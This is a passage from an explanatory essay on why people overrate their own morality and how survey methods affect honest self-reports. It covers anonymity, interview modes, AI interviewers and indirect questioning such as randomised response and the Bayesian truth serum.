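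Their next paper gives some support to the view that people mainly underrate others. In *Investigating the relationship between self-perceived moral superiority and moral behavior*, Tappin and McKay repeated the moral ratings with two new groups of just over 800 people each, and had them play games for small sums. In one game, a player could send some of her 20 cents to a partner, the researchers tripled whatever she sent, and the partner decided how much to return. In the other, a player chose how to divide 30 cents between herself and a stranger. People's superiority scores were unrelated to how much they sent, returned or shared.

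Participants' ratings of the average person accounted for 64% of the variation in superiority scores, while their ratings of themselves accounted for less than a quarter as much. People who score high on moral superiority are therefore mostly people with a low opinion of others. But this finding only concerns differences between participants. They could all overrate themselves by the same amount without adding to the variation.

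Self-ratings did predict behavior in the games, but only weakly. People who described themselves as more moral gave slightly more money, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.15, and even the largest correlation accounts for only about 2% of the variation in what people gave. People with a better opinion of others also gave slightly more. The superiority score subtracts people's opinion of others from their opinion of themselves, so the two links cancelled out.

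People may not be cynical about what others will do, even if they rate the average person's honesty as mediocre. In *Humans expect generosity*, participants guessed how much a player would give away in a game like the second one, and the most common guess was an equal split. About half of the players in Tappin and McKay's version split the money equally. Trait ratings can't show whether people overrate themselves or underrate others, so researchers need to compare what people expect of themselves and of others with what people do.

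### Predictions checked against behaviour

Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, made this comparison by asking people to predict their own and their peers' generous or selfless acts, then looking at how many people did the right thing. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives figures from this work and from a later experiment on whether people would help a research assistant who had spilled a box of jigsaw pieces.

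| Act | Predicted for self | Predicted for others | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperate with a partner in a laboratory game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Vote in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Help pick up the pieces, when alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Help pick up the pieces, in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

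The third column is higher than the last in every row, so people did not underrate others. They were too optimistic about others by 3 to 27 percentage points and about themselves by 23 to 67. For these acts, at least, the gap between self and others comes from people overrating themselves.

Epley and Dunning found that people overestimate how well they will behave partly because they ignore base rates, or how often people in general do such things, when predicting their own behaviour, though they readily use them to predict what others will do. The jigsaw experiment shows the same error. Participants expected that being in a group would make others less likely to help, by 22 points, close to the real drop of 27, but that it would make no difference to themselves. Dunning's explanation is that people see others as subject to circumstances and themselves as governed by their own intentions.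 A student who fully intends to buy a daffodil doesn't consider that she may be late for class when she passes the stall.

People's predictions about themselves are still informative in another sense, because those who say they will vote are more likely to vote than those who say they won't. But these predictions are only slightly more accurate than an outsider's. In one of the voting studies, people's predictions about their own voting correlated 0.51 with what they did, while predictions by peers who had received only five pieces of information about them correlated 0.48.

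The size of the error seems to vary between cultures. Children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many sweets they would give to other children, and a week later the researchers asked them to give some. Children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave many fewer than they had predicted, whereas children from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave about as many as they had predicted. Both groups predicted their peers' giving accurately. Tappin and McKay also note evidence that East Asian samples report less superiority than Western samples, so the 90% figure from American-style online samples may not apply everywhere.

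These are all predictions, though, so they are only indirect evidence about the donor and her £50. Some of the optimism may also be impression management, because people made their predictions to a researcher.

### People with a bad record

Most people could really be better than average if a few offenders drag down the mean, but this explanation of the better-than-average effect is much less plausible for the offenders themselves. *Behind bars but above the bar* (Sedikides, Meek and colleagues, 2014) therefore tested the effect on prisoners. According to Jarrett (2014), in *Jailed criminals think they are kinder, more trustworthy and honest*, the participants were 85 inmates of a prison in south-east England, mostly there for violence and robbery, who answered anonymously. They rated themselves above the average prisoner on all nine traits, including honesty, kindness and generosity. They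 also rated themselves above the average member of the community on every trait except being law-abiding, where they rated themselves average.

Sedikides and colleagues take this as evidence that people are motivated to see themselves favourably. The evidence is strongest for law-abidingness, where the prisoners' sentences contradict their self-ratings. It is weaker for kindness, because a man who robbed a shop may be kind to his family and friends, and the study did not measure how kind the prisoners were. Still, eight inflated ratings from one group would be hard to explain by different definitions of the traits alone. The prisoners rated themselves as superior on every trait except law-abidingness, where the facts were plainest.

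Clear facts don't always stop people from overrating themselves, though. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of 3,088 tournament chess players, who have published ratings based on their results. In an anonymous survey, about 60% said their rating was lower than they deserved, four times as many as said it was too high. Similarly, a prisoner can accept his conviction without accepting what it suggests about him.

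*Explaining the Better-Than-Average Effect Among Prisoners* (Taylor, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2020) compared 85 men in two British prisons, most of them convicted of sexual offences, with 67 men from the surrounding community. The prisoners thought their own crime was less planned and more out of character than the average prisoner's, and that they were less likely to reoffend. They also distinguished themselves from the person they had been when they committed the crime. But the guilt and blame they assigned to themselves did not differ significantly from what they assigned to the average prisoner. A man who reasons like this can admit his offence in a questionnaire and still sincerely call himself honest.

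### Appearing fair without paying for it

Much of this evidence relies on what people say about themselves, but the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues studied what people do when they can look fair and still get what they want. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* (Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange, 2019) describes their experiments. Each participant divided two tasks between herself and an anonymous partner. One task came with raffle tickets and the other with nothing. She could take the rewarded task, give it away, or flip a coin in private. In a typical experiment, about half chose the coin, and nine of the ten who did ended up with the rewarded task. A fair coin would give a result at least that lopsided about 1% of the time, so some of them probably ignored it. Participants who had chosen the coin nevertheless felt more moral than those who had taken the rewarded task without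 it.

Dong and colleagues ran three online versions with 1,151 Americans in total. The short task was now five minutes of arithmetic and the long one twenty. The second version replaced the coin with a computerised randomiser that secretly always assigned the long task, so anyone who started the short one must have cheated.

| Version | People | Took the short task openly | Chose the coin or randomiser | Of these, did the short task |
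|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own coin | 218 | 45% | 46% | 68% |
| Rigged randomiser | 326 | 22% | 72% | 88% |
| Own coin, larger sample | 607 | 53% | 40% | 69% |

In the first and third versions, the last column includes people who won the short task honestly, as half would with a fair coin. If q is the share of losers who cheat, the share who end up with the short task is 0.5 + 0.5q, which gives q of about 37% in the first version and 39% in the third. In the second version everyone lost, so the 88% is the cheating rate among losers. Oddly, the rate was much higher when a computer could detect the cheating. Dong and colleagues suggest that people may have doubted that the randomiser was random. The second version's instructions also explained that participants would have to start their task by hand, which some may have taken as permission to choose.

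Dong and colleagues also tested whether feeling morally superior makes people behave better. In the third version, they gave participants fake results from a personality test. They told half that they had scored higher on morality than about 90% of earlier participants, and the other half that they had scored about average. Of those told they had scored high, 51% passed up the chance to take the short task openly, compared with 43% of those told they were average. Among those who went on to flip a coin, the two groups cheated equally. Even the people who had just been told they were average rated themselves above the average person, at nearly 5 on a scale where 4 meant equal.

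Dong and colleagues also measured moral identity, using a short questionnaire on how important it is to respondents to be caring, fair, honest and so on. The results followed a similar pattern. In the third version, people who scored higher were more likely to make the fair-looking first choice, but no less likely to cheat on a coin flip that nobody could see. They did cheat less with the rigged randomiser. Dong and colleagues infer that the questionnaire partly measures how much people want to appear moral. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because only 242 people flipped a coin in the third version and the difference between the coin-flip and randomiser estimates is small enough to be due to chance.

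The coin flips also don't show what the cheats believed. Some presumably lied knowingly. Others may have flipped again because the first toss "didn't count", and believed they had been fair. Either way, if researchers later surveyed them about how they had divided the tasks, many would truthfully say that they had flipped a coin.

### Stricter with others

If moral questionnaires partly measure a wish to look good, people with high scores might be strict about others' conduct and lenient about their own. In *Being good to look good*, Dong, Kupfer and colleagues (2022) first tested this using the answers of 34,323 people from 25 countries to the 2004 European Social Survey. Interviewers had asked them how wrong offences such as making a false insurance claim were, how often they had committed such offences, and what they valued in life. People who said they cared about others' welfare judged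 the offences more harshly and reported committing fewer of them. Both links were somewhat stronger among people who also valued status and admiration.

The survey is large, but its effects are small. Caring about others accounted for about 2% of the variation in judgements among people who valued status highly, and about 1% among those who did not. People reported their own offences face to face, so those who value both kindness and admiration may commit fewer offences or may just admit to fewer. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which.

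They therefore ran experiments with 700 more people. In one, 198 participants in the Netherlands, mostly students, read about misconduct at work, such as telling a friend about a confidential project. Half imagined doing it themselves and half imagined a colleague doing it. Among participants who adjusted their behaviour most to win approval, those who called themselves more sensitive to injustice blamed the colleague more, but did not blame themselves more.

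Another experiment gave 201 Americans a real choice between splitting $10 equally and keeping $8 while giving away $2. The 69 who chose the selfish split then rated how acceptable it was. A further 100 people only observed, and rated both splits. Observers who scored high on moral identity condemned the selfish split more strongly than other observers did. Among people who had chosen it, moral identity was unrelated to how acceptable they found it. The gap between choosers and observers was clear only among people who cared a lot about status.

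Some of this apparent hypocrisy may arise because the people who judged themselves had all chosen the selfish split. Someone with strong moral views who found that split unacceptable would usually have chosen the equal one, and so would not have rated a selfish choice of her own. People with high scores did choose the equal split more often, and those who took $8 anyway probably saw nothing wrong with it. The Dutch experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decided at random who judged themselves, but its offences were imaginary.

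### Remembering oneself as more generous

The coin flips and double standards don't show that people hold false beliefs about what they did. Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, tested for such beliefs directly in five experiments with 3,190 people. Participants made five decisions about how to divide money with anonymous strangers. A few minutes later, after other tasks, the researchers unexpectedly asked them what percentage they had given on average, and paid them for accurate answers. On average, participants remembered giving more than they had.

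From the second experiment on, Carlson and colleagues also asked participants, before they made their choices, how much it would be fair to give. This let them separate people who fell short of their own standard from people who met it. Only those who fell short remembered themselves as more generous than they had been. People who gave little but thought it was fair remembered accurately.

Another possible explanation is that people with hazy memories fill the gap with the amount they think is fair, as Lee and Sargeant suggested some charity donors do. In that case, people who gave more than their own standard should remember giving less than they did. But their errors went in both directions about equally often, whereas when people who gave less than their standard misremembered, they mostly recalled giving more than they had.

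In the last experiment, Carlson and colleagues required new participants to make exactly the choices that earlier participants had made freely. As a group, the new participants showed no significant bias. Among those whose forced choices fell short of their own standard, the people who said they felt partly responsible anyway still made some flattering errors in recall, while the 138 who felt no responsibility at all remembered accurately. Carlson and colleagues point out that these two groups may have differed in other ways too, since participants decided for themselves how responsible they felt.

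Many people also show no bias. In the third experiment, 143 people fell short of their own standard, and 79 of them recalled their average exactly. The overall effect comes from a minority whose errors tended in one direction, and the experiment involved small sums and a delay of minutes. A survey about the past year leaves much more room for forgetting, but these experiments don't show how much larger the error would be.

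Carlson and colleagues think these people probably misremembered rather than lied, because the answers were anonymous, participants would never meet the strangers again, lying cost them money, and the researchers already had the true figures. Those are good reasons, but people do sometimes tell pointless lies, such as denying convictions that are on file in the courts. The forced choices don't help distinguish these explanations, since someone who had no say in the amounts has no more reason to lie about them than to misremember them. The participants' confidence is better evidence. People who had fallen short were less confident in their memories than people who hadn't, as one would expect if they were unsure of the figure.

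*Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) presents an economic theory of why such memories might be useful. In it, a person doesn't know exactly how moral she is and infers it partly from her own past actions. She is happier, and more persuasive to others, if she concludes that she is good. She can protect that conclusion by avoiding information about the harm she does, or by forgetting what she did. On this account, the donor who gave £20 can misreport without intending to deceive anybody, if she recalls her generous moments a little more easily than the others and answers the survey honestly from memory. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest paying for accuracy as one remedy when people misreport to protect their self-image, but Carlson and colleagues paid for accuracy in every experiment and still found the bias.

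## Do people admit more when their names are withheld?

A donor who mistakenly remembers giving £50 will write £50 whether or not her name is on the form. Anonymity can only correct the answers of people who know what they did and would rather hide it. Ong and Weiss (2000), in *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, measured how much it changes such people's answers.

Ong and Weiss studied 155 undergraduates who had the chance to consult a forbidden book during a test, and they had independent evidence about cheating for 79 of them. A later questionnaire included a question about cheating on a test. Some students gave their names under a promise of confidentiality, and others answered anonymously. Among the students who had cheated, 25% of those promised confidentiality admitted it, compared with 74% of those who answered anonymously.

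The samples were small, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Even if only 20 of the 79 students had cheated, ten in each group, a gap of 49 percentage points would be about two and a half times its standard error. Ong and Weiss also told some students that such behaviour was common and others that it was rare, but this had no effect on what they admitted.

The study is less informative about accuracy, because the question was about cheating on a test in general, while the evidence concerned one particular test. A student who had used the book might confess while thinking of a school exam, and a student who had not used it might truthfully confess to cheating on such an exam. So the two percentages measure how willing cheats were to admit cheating, which may differ from how accurately they reported using the book.

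They also leave out the students who hadn't used the book. If anonymity leads some innocent people to confess, it creates errors as well as removing them. Suppose a share p of a group did something, and anonymity lowers the false negative rate by 49 points, as it did here. The share of wrong answers falls by 0.49p. If anonymity also raises the false positive rate by f, the share of wrong answers rises by (1 − p)f. Anonymity therefore makes the survey less accurate overall when

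f > 0.49p / (1 − p).

If half the group did it, false confessions would have to rise by 49 points, which is hard to imagine. If one person in ten did it, a rise of about 5 points would be enough.

### The cost in effort

One reason an anonymous person might confess to something she hadn't done is that she isn't paying attention. In *Complete Anonymity Compromises the Accuracy of Self-Reports*, Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012) argue that anonymity removes accountability as well as the reason to lie. If nobody can trace an answer to her, nobody can blame her for a careless one, so she has less reason to make an effort to remember. Survey researchers call this satisficing, which means giving an answer just good enough to get to the next question.

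Lelkes and colleagues ran three experiments in which they covertly recorded what participants did, such as which websites they visited or how many sweets they ate, and then asked them about it. In all three, the average error was about 2 to 2.5 times as large for anonymous participants as for those who gave their names. Anonymous participants were off by an average of 1.67 websites in the first experiment (73 participants), against 0.70 for named participants. The average errors were 10.44 against 5.28 sweets in the second (89 participants) and 1.80 against 0.71 in the third (86 participants).

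These experiments are small, and some of the results were only marginally significant. With about 44 people in each group, one person who is off by 100 sweets adds more than two sweets to the group's average error. All three experiments point the same way, which is somewhat reassuring, but even with no real effect they would all point that way by chance one time in eight.

The stakes in these experiments were also trivial. Few people mind a researcher knowing how many sweets they ate, so participants had little reason to lie even under their own names. The experiments therefore mostly measure how much anonymity reduces the effort people put into answering accurately. Ong and Weiss's students had broken a rule and could easily remember whether they had ever cheated, so that study mostly measures how much anonymity increases candour.

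Careless answering alone can't explain Ong and Weiss's result. Suppose that a share r of the anonymous cheats ticked a box at random, and that the rest admitted cheating at the same 25% rate as the named cheats. The overall admission rate would be 0.25(1 − r) + 0.5r, which reaches only 50% even if everyone ticked at random. The actual rate was 74%, so many of the anonymous cheats must have chosen to admit it.

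A survey with larger individual errors can still give a more accurate average. For example, suppose that people who give their names understate their drinking by exactly two glasses a week, while anonymous people are typically off by three glasses in a random direction. The named answer will be closer to the truth for most individuals. But in a survey of 1,000 people, the random errors mostly cancel out, so the anonymous average is off by about 0.1 glasses, while the named average is still two glasses too low. The anonymous survey is therefore better for estimating the average, though the named one might be better for identifying which individuals drink heavily.

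Random answers to yes-or-no questions inflate admissions of rare conduct, because someone who ticks at random says yes half the time. If 11% of innocent people ticked at random, more than 5% of all innocent people would confess falsely. By the calculation above, that is enough to cancel the gain from anonymity when only one person in ten is guilty.

### Confidentiality, anonymity and pseudonyms

Ong and Weiss promised confidentiality to the students who gave their names, meaning that the researchers would know who gave each answer but wouldn't tell anyone else. Not even the researchers could link the anonymous students to their answers. The extra confessions therefore came from students who didn't want the researchers to know, or who didn't trust them to keep quiet.

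*Online Masquerade*, a paper on free speech on the internet, describes pseudonymity as a weaker form of anonymity. Readers can tell that several posts share an author and can hold that persona to account, but they can't learn the author's real name. In a survey, a pseudonym might in principle keep some of the accountability that makes people careful, without exposing them in a way that leads them to lie.

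In *Effects of anonymity on decision making and evaluations of others' decisions*, Terai, Kai and Oi (2025) had participants respond to moral dilemmas under their real names, under a nickname or in complete anonymity, and also judge other people's decisions. This design can show whether being identifiable sways moral answers, but not which answers are sincere, because nobody has a record of what a person really thinks about a dilemma.

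Two smaller experiments on moral dilemmas found no effect of an audience. In *Live or die?*, Crayco (2007) led some of 30 undergraduates to expect to discuss their answers in public and the others to believe that their answers would stay private. The two groups answered alike. In *You can't judge me!*, an experiment with 62 people in a virtual environment, a virtual observer made no difference. With about 15 people in each group, Crayco could reliably detect only a very large effect. People may also feel less need to hide a view about an imaginary case than something they have done.

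Many online surveys that researchers call anonymous are pseudonymous, because the websites that supply paid participants give each one a permanent ID that goes with every answer. Lease and colleagues showed in 2013 that the supposedly anonymous IDs on Amazon Mechanical Turk could reveal personal information (cited by Bursztyn and colleagues). The players who denied cheating at dice in Höglinger and Jann's experiment came from that site. Their IDs can't fully explain the denials, though, since the players in the roll-a-six game also had IDs and mostly told the truth.

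### Promises that people don't believe

Respondents also have reason to doubt that a survey is anonymous, even if it collects no ID. Bursztyn and colleagues cite Sweeney's calculation that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans. Surveys often ask for all three or something close to them, and researchers often publish their data. A respondent who doesn't admit a crime in such a survey may therefore be acting out of prudence.

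A promise of anonymity works only if respondents believe it, and they usually can't check it. Bursztyn and colleagues compare such promises to what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that a dishonest speaker could make as easily as an honest one. Studies that check anonymous answers against actual behavior illustrate the problem. Ong and Weiss found that 74% of the anonymous cheats confessed, but they needed some way to sort the anonymous forms by who had cheated, so the students had less privacy than they thought.

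Reassurance can also raise suspicion. If a questionnaire about eating habits opens with three paragraphs on encryption, respondents may wonder what questions will follow. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that heavy emphasis on anonymity can make a question seem sensitive, so that people skip it or answer defensively. They recommend assuring people of anonymity without dwelling on it, and testing beforehand whether the assurance works as intended.

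It is unclear how often reassurance backfires in practice, because there is little evidence on anonymity guarantees. Bursztyn and colleagues cite Tourangeau and Yan's conclusion that people admit more drug use and tax evasion when assured of anonymity. They also cite Barmettler and colleagues, who hid participants' decisions in three money games from the experimenter and found no significant change in how they played. The two findings are compatible because the games measured behavior rather than self-reports.

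Statistics Norway ran into a related problem in 1971, when its interviewers visited people at home to ask about local elections. Anyone who preferred not to answer a question aloud could write to the agency instead. According to *Ulike innsamlingsmåter i Velgerundersøkelsen 2019* (Kleven and Bergseteren, 2023), a Statistics Norway report on different ways of collecting survey answers, people often didn't say that they found a question sensitive, and instead gave the answer they thought the interviewer wanted. This is unsurprising, because asking for privacy on one question suggests to the interviewer that the person has something to hide. A privacy measure that applies to everyone avoids this problem, as do indirect questions, which hide the answer itself.

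### By phone or on the web

The simplest measure that applies to everyone is to remove the interviewer. *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys* (Diekmann, Höglinger and Jann, 2012) cites a study by Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau that checked people's answers about their own bad grades. Of those with poor grades, 83% falsely denied having them by phone and 62% did so online. Of those with an unsatisfactory grade, 33% falsely denied it by phone and 20% online.

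Kleven and Bergseteren had records of who voted in Norway's 2019 local elections. Statistics Norway randomly assigned one sample of about 4,000 people to either a phone interview or a web form. Of those who answered by phone, 4.2% said they had voted when they hadn't, compared with 2.8% of those who answered on the web. Only 0.3% in each group wrongly said they hadn't voted.

These percentages are shares of all respondents. The last column of the table gives the false positive rate, calculated from Kleven and Bergseteren's figures.

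| Group | Had not voted | Falsely claimed to have voted (share of all) | Falsely claimed to have voted (share of non-voters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered by phone | 22.8% | 4.2% | 18% |
| Answered on the web | 21.0% | 2.8% | 13% |
| Assigned to phone and stayed | 19.7% | 4.0% | 20% |
| Assigned to web and stayed | 18.5% | 3.1% | 17% |

The first two rows don't compare randomly assigned groups, because hundreds of people switched from one method to the other. The gap is smaller among those who stayed with the method they were assigned. Bursztyn and colleagues describe the difference between 4.2% and 2.8% as significant, which slightly overstates the evidence. Kleven and Bergseteren found a significant difference with a one-sided test. But when they looked only at non-voters and controlled for age, education and switching, their 95% confidence interval included no difference, though a 90%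 interval would have excluded it. Phone interviews probably make a few more non-voters claim to have voted, but most non-voters told the truth either way.

Removing the interviewer also changes who takes part. Statistics Norway drew a second sample of about 6,000 people and offered them only the web form. About 37% replied, compared with 55% in the sample that used both phone and web. In the web-only sample, 35% of people hadn't voted, but non-voters made up only 17% of those who replied, compared with 22% of those who replied in the phone-and-web sample. Interviewers therefore brought in far more non-voters than they led to lie about voting, so a researcher estimating turnout would be better off using them.

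The method of asking made much more difference to answers about attitudes. By phone, 48% of people expressed high trust in their municipal council, compared with 35% on the web. Only 9% expressed low trust by phone, compared with 20% on the web. The share who felt a "very strong" attachment to Norway was about 18 points higher by phone. These gaps persisted when Kleven and Bergseteren controlled for background characteristics.

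Phone respondents may have given more positive answers because they wanted to sound loyal and trusting to the interviewer, or because people tend to pick the last option they hear, which on these scales was the most positive one. The first explanation fits the answers about trust better, because the extra phone answers were concentrated at 7 and 8 on a scale that ran to 10. The two groups may also have differed in ways that the controls missed. No record exists of how much a person trusts the council, so nobody can say whether the phone answers are too positive or the web answers too negative. Most questions in surveys of people's values also ask about things that can't be checked against a record.

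### Do people confess more to a machine?

An AI interviewer might combine the advantages of the two methods. It can ask follow-up questions and encourage people to continue, as a human interviewer does, but the respondent has no human to impress. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, lists sensitive topics such as money and sexuality among the cases where they may be particularly useful.

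Most of the evidence so far is about how people feel. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) describes two phone surveys by an AI interviewer that included questions on personal finances, crime and violence. Most respondents said they were at least as comfortable with the AI as with a human, but nobody in the first survey and only six people in the second preferred the AI.

The economist Xavier Jaravel told Fast Company Middle East that after AI-led interviews, including one with French voters, half of the respondents said they would prefer an AI again. About 15% would have preferred a human, and the rest were indifferent. He said respondents saw the AI as non-judgmental. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 31 of 66 participants said they had felt less pressure than with a human researcher. But when asked to compare the two, 38% leaned towards the human and 20%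 towards the AI, though the question was ambiguously worded. Everyone in these studies had agreed to talk to an AI, so the people who most dislike the idea are probably missing.

People who feel more at ease may not be more honest. *MimiTalk* (2025) comes closer to measuring honesty by comparing interviews led by an AI with interviews led by humans. Participants were more candid with the AI on sensitive topics, including academic integrity and unethical uses of AI, but human interviewers drew out richer examples, including specific negative experiences. Perhaps people will admit wrongdoing to a machine but won't describe it in much detail.

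*Can AI interview?* (2026) uses a cleaner design. It randomly assigned people to a human or an AI interviewer and told them which they had. Both interviewers had the same instructions and used the same chat window, so the main difference was who was asking. This design can show whether people say more to a machine, but either study would also need records of what people did to show that the additional admissions are true.

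An older study, by Van der Heijden and colleagues (2000), did have records to check answers against. It questioned people who had committed benefit fraud, some face to face and some by computer. In person, 75% of them denied it, and according to Bursztyn and colleagues' comparison with the records, people admitted it even less often to the computer. That computer couldn't hold a conversation, so the result may not carry over to current AI interviewers. But the respondents had good reason to be wary of it. Answering a computer spared them an interviewer's disapproval, but the people who read its files could still stop their benefits. People who fear a material loss will care more about who sees their answers than about who asks the questions.

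A similar distinction may explain why studies of medical chatbots disagree. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* reviews research in which people who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing things and less impression management, but also research suggesting that distrust of machines may outweigh this effect in high-stakes settings such as healthcare.

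People can also agree too readily with a machine. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,800 people in which chatbots classified respondents' answers during the interview. Respondents tended to agree with the chatbot, which slightly increased the number of false positives. If a chatbot suggested to someone that what she had described was cheating, she might say yes just to move on, and a researcher counting confessions would mistake this for candour.

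People who open up to a chatbot may reveal who they are. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews, a subject many applicants would rather not be quoted on. Participants often shared more personal detail than the questions required. Li and colleagues point out that AI agents with web search can now use such details to identify interviewees, so removing names from transcripts may not keep them anonymous for long.

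They tested two remedies. Some participants could edit their transcript freely afterwards, and others got suggestions from an AI that flagged names, places, times and employers and proposed vaguer replacements. The AI's suggestions significantly reduced identifying detail, and the answers remained about as relevant and clear as before. Free editing was less reliable because some people added new disclosures. Participants reported feeling about equally in control of their privacy whether or not they could edit.

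## Can indirect questions get the truth?

Indirect questioning requires less trust from respondents than a promise of anonymity does. It mixes each answer with chance or with harmless facts, so the answer cannot prove what a respondent did, even if her name is on the form. Researchers know the odds, so they can still estimate how common the conduct is in the group. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the first such method, randomised response, in 1965.

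### How chance hides an answer

In Warner's design, a respondent privately uses something like a die to pick one of two opposite statements. Van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues, in *A comparison of randomized response, CASAQ, and direct questioning*, illustrate it with undeclared income. If the die shows 1 or 2, the respondent says whether "I reported all extra income last year" is true of her. If it shows 3 to 6, she does the same for "I did not report all extra income last year". The interviewer hears "yes" or "no" without knowing which statement it refers to. If π is the share of people who hid income, then

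share of "yes" answers = 1/3 × (1 − π) + 2/3 × π.

If 40% of people say yes, π must be 20%. But because both statements are about the sensitive topic, respondents may suspect a mathematical trick that exposes them. Later versions often instead tell some people which answer to give.

For example, a researcher asks 100 people whether they have ever used illegal drugs, and each flips a coin in private. Those who get tails must say yes whatever the truth is, and those who get heads answer honestly. Suppose 20 people say no. All 20 must have got heads. About 50 people got heads, so the other 30 of them said yes and meant it, and the estimate is 30 out of 50, or 60%. In general,

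estimate = (share who say yes − share told to say yes) / share told to answer honestly,

which here is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60.

In the crosswise model, which Höglinger and Jann tested in their dice games, respondents consider two questions, such as whether they use drugs and whether their mother's birthday is in January or February. They say only whether their two answers are the same, and no one is told to say yes. About a sixth of mothers have a birthday in those months, so if p is the share of drug users, the share who answer "same" is p/6 + 5(1 − p)/6. If 70% answer "same", p is 20%.

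The list experiment, which Judith Droitcour Miller introduced in 1984, uses counting instead of chance. One group sees three harmless statements, such as liking coffee, owning a pet and having travelled abroad, and each person says how many apply to her, but not which. A second group sees the same three plus "I have used illegal drugs". If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.3, the extra 0.5 must come from the added statement, so an estimated 50% have used drugs. Koller and colleagues' questions about litter worked in much the same way. Anyone who answers "four" reveals that she has used drugs, so Bursztyn and colleagues recommend harmless statements that seldom apply to the same person.

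All these methods add noise. Suppose that each of the three harmless statements is true of half the population, independently of the others, and that half have used drugs. With 1,000 people split into two groups, the list estimate has a standard error of about 5.9 percentage points, compared with about 1.6 for a direct question to all 1,000. The list experiment would need about 14 times as many people to match that precision, though better-chosen statements would reduce that number.

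### A reward for surprising answers

Randomised response and lists try to make honesty safe. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, tries to make it pay, even when nobody can check the answers. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts how other people will answer it. She then earns more if her own answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. (She also earns something for predicting accurately.)

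The main part of the score is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's actual share to its typical predicted share. Suppose 30% of students say they cheated, when the typical prediction was 20%. "Yes" gets ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, and "no" gets ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13.

This should reward honesty because people tend to treat themselves as evidence about others. A student who cheated will probably think cheating is more common than her classmates realise, so she expects "yes" to be a more common answer than they predict. A student who didn't cheat expects the same of "no". Each therefore expects to do best by telling the truth, provided that the others do too. The proof relies on assumptions that real surveys are unlikely to satisfy. Few respondents will work through the argument, so most will have to take the researchers' word that honesty is the best strategy.

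Prelec and two colleagues used the method to ask American academic psychologists about their own research. They emailed 5,964 people, and 2,155 answered questions about ten questionable practices. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers couldn't pay individuals by score, so they promised a donation to a charity of the respondent's choice. The size of the donation depended on the truthfulness of the answers, as measured by the scoring system, for one group but not the other.

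The serum made little difference to how many psychologists admitted to practices they found easy to defend. Without it, 63.4% admitted leaving some of a study's measures out of a paper, and with it 66.5% did. Admissions of some less defensible practices rose more. Admissions of presenting an unexpected finding as if it had been predicted from the start rose from 27.0% to 35.0%, and of falsifying data from 0.6% to 1.7%. One would expect this pattern if the serum works, because people have more reason to lie about worse conduct. But the rise for falsification could be due to chance, and without that item the link between how indefensible a practice was and how much the serum raised admissions was much weaker.

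The psychologists also guessed how many of their colleagues had done each thing, and how many of those would admit it. Prelec and his colleagues combined these guesses with the admissions and estimated that 9% had falsified data, more than five times the share who admitted it. Most of that estimate comes from the psychologists' guesses about each other, and nobody had records to check it against.

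### Confessions from people already caught

The usual argument for indirect questions is that they produce more confessions. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues in which randomised response raised the reported rate of stigmatised behaviour by 11 percentage points on average. This is an improvement only if the higher rate is more accurate. That "more-is-better" assumption is safe if innocent people never confess.

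One way to guarantee that is to question only guilty people, as van der Heijden and his colleagues did in their study of benefit fraud. They obtained the addresses of people whom officials in three Dutch cities had caught between 1991 and 1994, and sent interviewers to visit them in 1995. The interviewers didn't know that anyone had been caught, and the respondents didn't know that the researchers would find out they had been. The question, which didn't use the word "fraud", was whether they had ever failed to declare part of their income to the social security department.

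Of the 99 people who faced a direct question, 25% admitted it, as did 19% of the 47 who typed their answers into a computer. Two other groups used randomised response:

- 96 people rolled two dice. They said yes if the total was 2, 3 or 4, said no if it was 11 or 12, and otherwise answered honestly. The estimate was 43%.
- 105 people drew a card from each of two stacks, one with 80% red cards and the other with 20%. Those who had hidden income named the colour of the first card, and the rest named the colour of the second. The estimate was 49%.

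Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large, but confusion might explain part of them. If everyone in the dice group had said yes or no at random, half would have said yes, and the formula would have given (0.50 − 0.167) / 0.75, or 44%. If everyone in the card group had named a colour at random, the estimate would have been 50%. The actual estimates were almost identical to these.

That is probably a coincidence. Interviewers thought that 17% of people found the dice procedure difficult and 21% the cards. If those people had answered at random and everyone else had confessed at the 25% rate found by direct questioning, the estimates would have been about 28% and 30%, so confusion on that scale explains only a small part of the increase. Van der Heijden and colleagues also tried the cards in a survey of the general Dutch population. For car ownership, the method gave almost the same estimate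 as a direct question (68% against 67%). It estimated that 30% had a personal loan, which matched the national credit register, although only 16% admitted to one when asked directly. It estimated votes for two extreme right-wing parties at zero, which was about right. Random answers would have produced an estimate of 50% for every question.

Even so, about half of the convicted fraudsters denied the fraud under the best method. Other researchers who could check answers against records got less encouraging results. The table uses figures from Bursztyn and colleagues. Each study asked one group directly and another with randomised response, and the table gives the true figure for each group.

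| Conduct | Direct: true | Direct: reported | Randomised: true | Randomised: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drove drunk in the past year | 100% | 54% | 100% | 65% |
| Went bankrupt in the past year | 100% | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Has a prior conviction | 100% | 58% | 100% | 60% |
| Received unemployment benefits | 100% | 87% | 100% | 85% |
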